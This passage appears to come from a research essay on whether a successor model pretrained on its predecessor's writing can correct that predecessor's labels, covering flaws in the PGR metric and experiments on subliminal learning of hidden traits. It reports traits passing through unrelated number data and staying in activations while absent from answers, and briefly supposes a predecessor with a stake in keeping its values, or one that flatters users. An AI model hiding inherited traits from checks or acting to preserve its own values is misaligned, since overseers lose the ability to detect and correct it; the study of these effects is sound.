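The first three successors have the same PGR, although the gain from the human corpus is seven times the gain from the corpus written from memory. When the ceiling equals the supervisor's accuracy, PGR is zero divided by zero. When the ceiling is lower than the supervisor's accuracy, because the predecessor's text left out some of what the predecessor knew, both the gain and the gap are negative. The student in the last row is two points worse than its supervisor but has a PGR of 2, even though a PGR of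 1 normally indicates perfect recovery.

PGR is unreliable even before the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling reaches zero. On a test of 10,000 questions, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points. If the supervisor scored 84%, the measured ceiling were 84.1%, and the student scored 84.4% by luck, the student's PGR would be 4.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets negative PGR values to zero. When the ceiling is above the supervisor's accuracy, this would hide cases where the student does worse than its supervisor. It would also leave the misleading 2.0 in the last row unchanged. EleutherAI avoided the problem in its experiments by leaving out four of 25 datasets, on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

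Any measure of how close a student comes to its own ceiling has a similar weakness. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that a supervisor's errors hold the student back where the student's main features cover something that the supervisor's do not. If the two models had the same features, the supervisor's errors would not hold the student back at all, but that would be because the student had no higher ceiling to reach.

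A study of successors needs to report the absolute gain and the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. It also needs a comparison successor pretrained on human-written text, because one way a predecessor-written corpus might do harm is by lowering the ceiling.

All of these measurements require some verified answers. Li and Cai prove that unlimited unlabeled data cannot replace those answers. They describe two possible worlds that a developer without verified answers could not tell apart, because the questions, labels and student outputs would be the same in both. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers squared error by 3 in the first world and raises it by 1 in the second.

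### No direct experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how the weak-to-strong gain depends on who wrote the student's pretraining corpus. The checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining. The conclusion that the gain shrinks as the predecessor writes more of the corpus from memory is therefore an inference from evidence that students need pretraining, evidence that copying loses rare facts, and experiments with artificial label errors.

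Burns and colleagues ran an experiment close to a small version of the missing test. Before training students to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, they trained them on the replies without the preferences. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the students may have learned from them what a good reply looks like. The team suggested that future work use replies only from weaker models. A more direct test would compare students trained on the supervisor's replies with students trained on human replies, keeping the labels the same. Even this would test only extra training on top of a human corpus, rather than pretraining on a corpus written entirely by the predecessor.

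### Careful text and quick labels

The inference is too strict because knowledge from the predecessor can still help correct the predecessor's labels. A model may write much better text than its labels suggest. It might spend several pages working through a problem for the corpus but label a similar problem in one step, much as a professor might write a reliable textbook but mark exams less reliably when hurried.

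Suppose the predecessor solves 70% of a set of problems when it answers immediately and 90% when it writes out its working. Its worked solutions fill the successor's pretraining corpus, and the successor learns to solve 88%. If the developer then finetunes the successor on the predecessor's immediate answers and it keeps this ability, the weak-to-strong gain is 18 percentage points, even though all of the successor's knowledge came from its supervisor.

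A model can learn from text written at its own level of ability, as Llama 3.1 8B did from articles it had rephrased itself. Kim and colleagues report the same for a model with 3 billion parameters, though rephrasing helped only once models were large enough. Both models were given the articles to rephrase, so the results support training on rewritten sources more than training on text written from memory.

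This objection shows that the gain need not disappear. But if the developer had asked the predecessor to label carefully, 90% of the labels would have been right and the successor's gain would have been −2 points. The 18-point gain comes from hasty labeling and does not show that the successor can correct the predecessor at its best. The gain may still be valuable, because careful labels take more work to produce and one careful corpus can improve answers to many later questions.

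A fair test would compare the successor with the predecessor's most careful answers as well as with its labels. The errors left in those answers would mostly be ones the predecessor repeats even when it writes carefully, such as a wrong boiling point it gives with high confidence.

### Conclusions the predecessor missed

A more capable successor might also make inferences from the predecessor's text that the predecessor did not. Suppose the text correctly gives the boiling points of two solvents in different documents, but the predecessor mislabels a question about which will boil first when heated. A successor that combines the two facts can correct the label.

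The successor might even detect some factual errors. If one document states that a compound boils at 80 degrees and another describes it as a liquid at 90 degrees under the same pressure, at least one of them is wrong. The contradiction gives the successor a reason to doubt a label that repeats the first figure, but it doesn't provide the correct boiling point.

Two earlier findings are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues' larger students gained more than smaller ones from the same synthetic text, and Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines whether a student could outperform a teacher with the same capacity and training method. In its mathematical model, training restricts the student to a subspace that can keep more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or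 the reverse, depending on the setup. A student may therefore not need greater capability to outperform its teacher, although removing noise would not correct a consistent misconception.

This gain, like others from extra computation, is likely to be largest in mathematics and programming and smallest for facts that someone had to observe. In mathematics, a successor might keep a substantial gain even with a corpus written entirely from memory.

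The successor would also have to keep its better reasoning while training on flawed labels, but the forgetting that Moniri and Hassani warn about could prevent this. For a successor pretrained on many of its predecessor's wrong conclusions, predicting the next one might be easier than working out the right answer.

### When copying is the aim

For some labels, the predecessor's own judgment is the standard. For example, a developer that has trained a predecessor to tell users plainly when medical evidence is uncertain may want the successor to imitate it. A predecessor with a stake in keeping its values would presumably favour imitation too, though there is little research on how models regard their successors.

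The predecessor's label can be wrong in two senses. It can be wrong about the world, such as by giving the wrong boiling point, which new evidence about chemistry would expose. It can also misstate the predecessor's own aims, for instance when the predecessor hurriedly prefers a reassuring reply that it would reject on reflection. Evidence about how the predecessor usually answers would expose that error.

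Pretraining on text written by its predecessor helps a successor correct labels that misstate the predecessor's aims. If the text contains thousands of replies that explain uncertainty plainly, the successor can recognise a label that favours false reassurance as an exception. The same text could make the successor worse at correcting its predecessor's factual errors, even while helping it preserve its predecessor's values.

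Preserving those values is good only if the developer approves of them. Suppose the predecessor consistently flatters users, and its corpus and labels both show this. The labels accurately reflect its aims, so they don't conflict with the corpus. But the developer considers the flattery a mistake, and correcting it requires a standard from outside the predecessor. The objection therefore shows that the argument doesn't apply to one class of labels, but the problem remains for facts and for values that people are supposed to set.

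### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor might also inherit preferences that the text does not mention. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and have it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences often acquires the preference, even when the researchers first remove everything except digits and punctuation.

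Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. They used small base models, mostly Pythia-160M, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control did and, among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming that animal.

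| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |

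Sharing a checkpoint makes the transfer much stronger, but transfer can happen without it. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of its number sequences, teacher-student pairs from the same checkpoint had no consistent advantage.

The transfer can also persist through a chain of students. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, finetuned three teachers to prefer owls and trained a chain of ten students from each. Every student started as a fresh copy of the same base model and was trained only on numbers generated by the model before it. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. The first students did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the base model never did in 300 answers. These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers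 for producing plenty of usable data.

Removing the default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes each conversation, stopped the tenth students from mentioning owls, but their internal activations still shifted toward the owl preference on every test prompt. A developer who checked only the successor's answers could therefore miss an inherited trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often gain related traits as well as the teacher's own, so a check for one preference could miss others.

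These results matter most for a successor that starts from its predecessor's weights or from the same base model. The experiments finetuned models that were already at least partly pretrained, so they didn't test a successor pretrained from random weights. Tang and colleagues found that very early pretraining checkpoints acquired almost none of a teacher's preference, but slightly later ones did acquire it. A predecessor-written corpus might therefore transmit traits for most of pretraining, but nobody has tested this at scale. The experiments also tested only simple preferences for animals, colours and trees, not whether factual errors can pass through unrelated text too.
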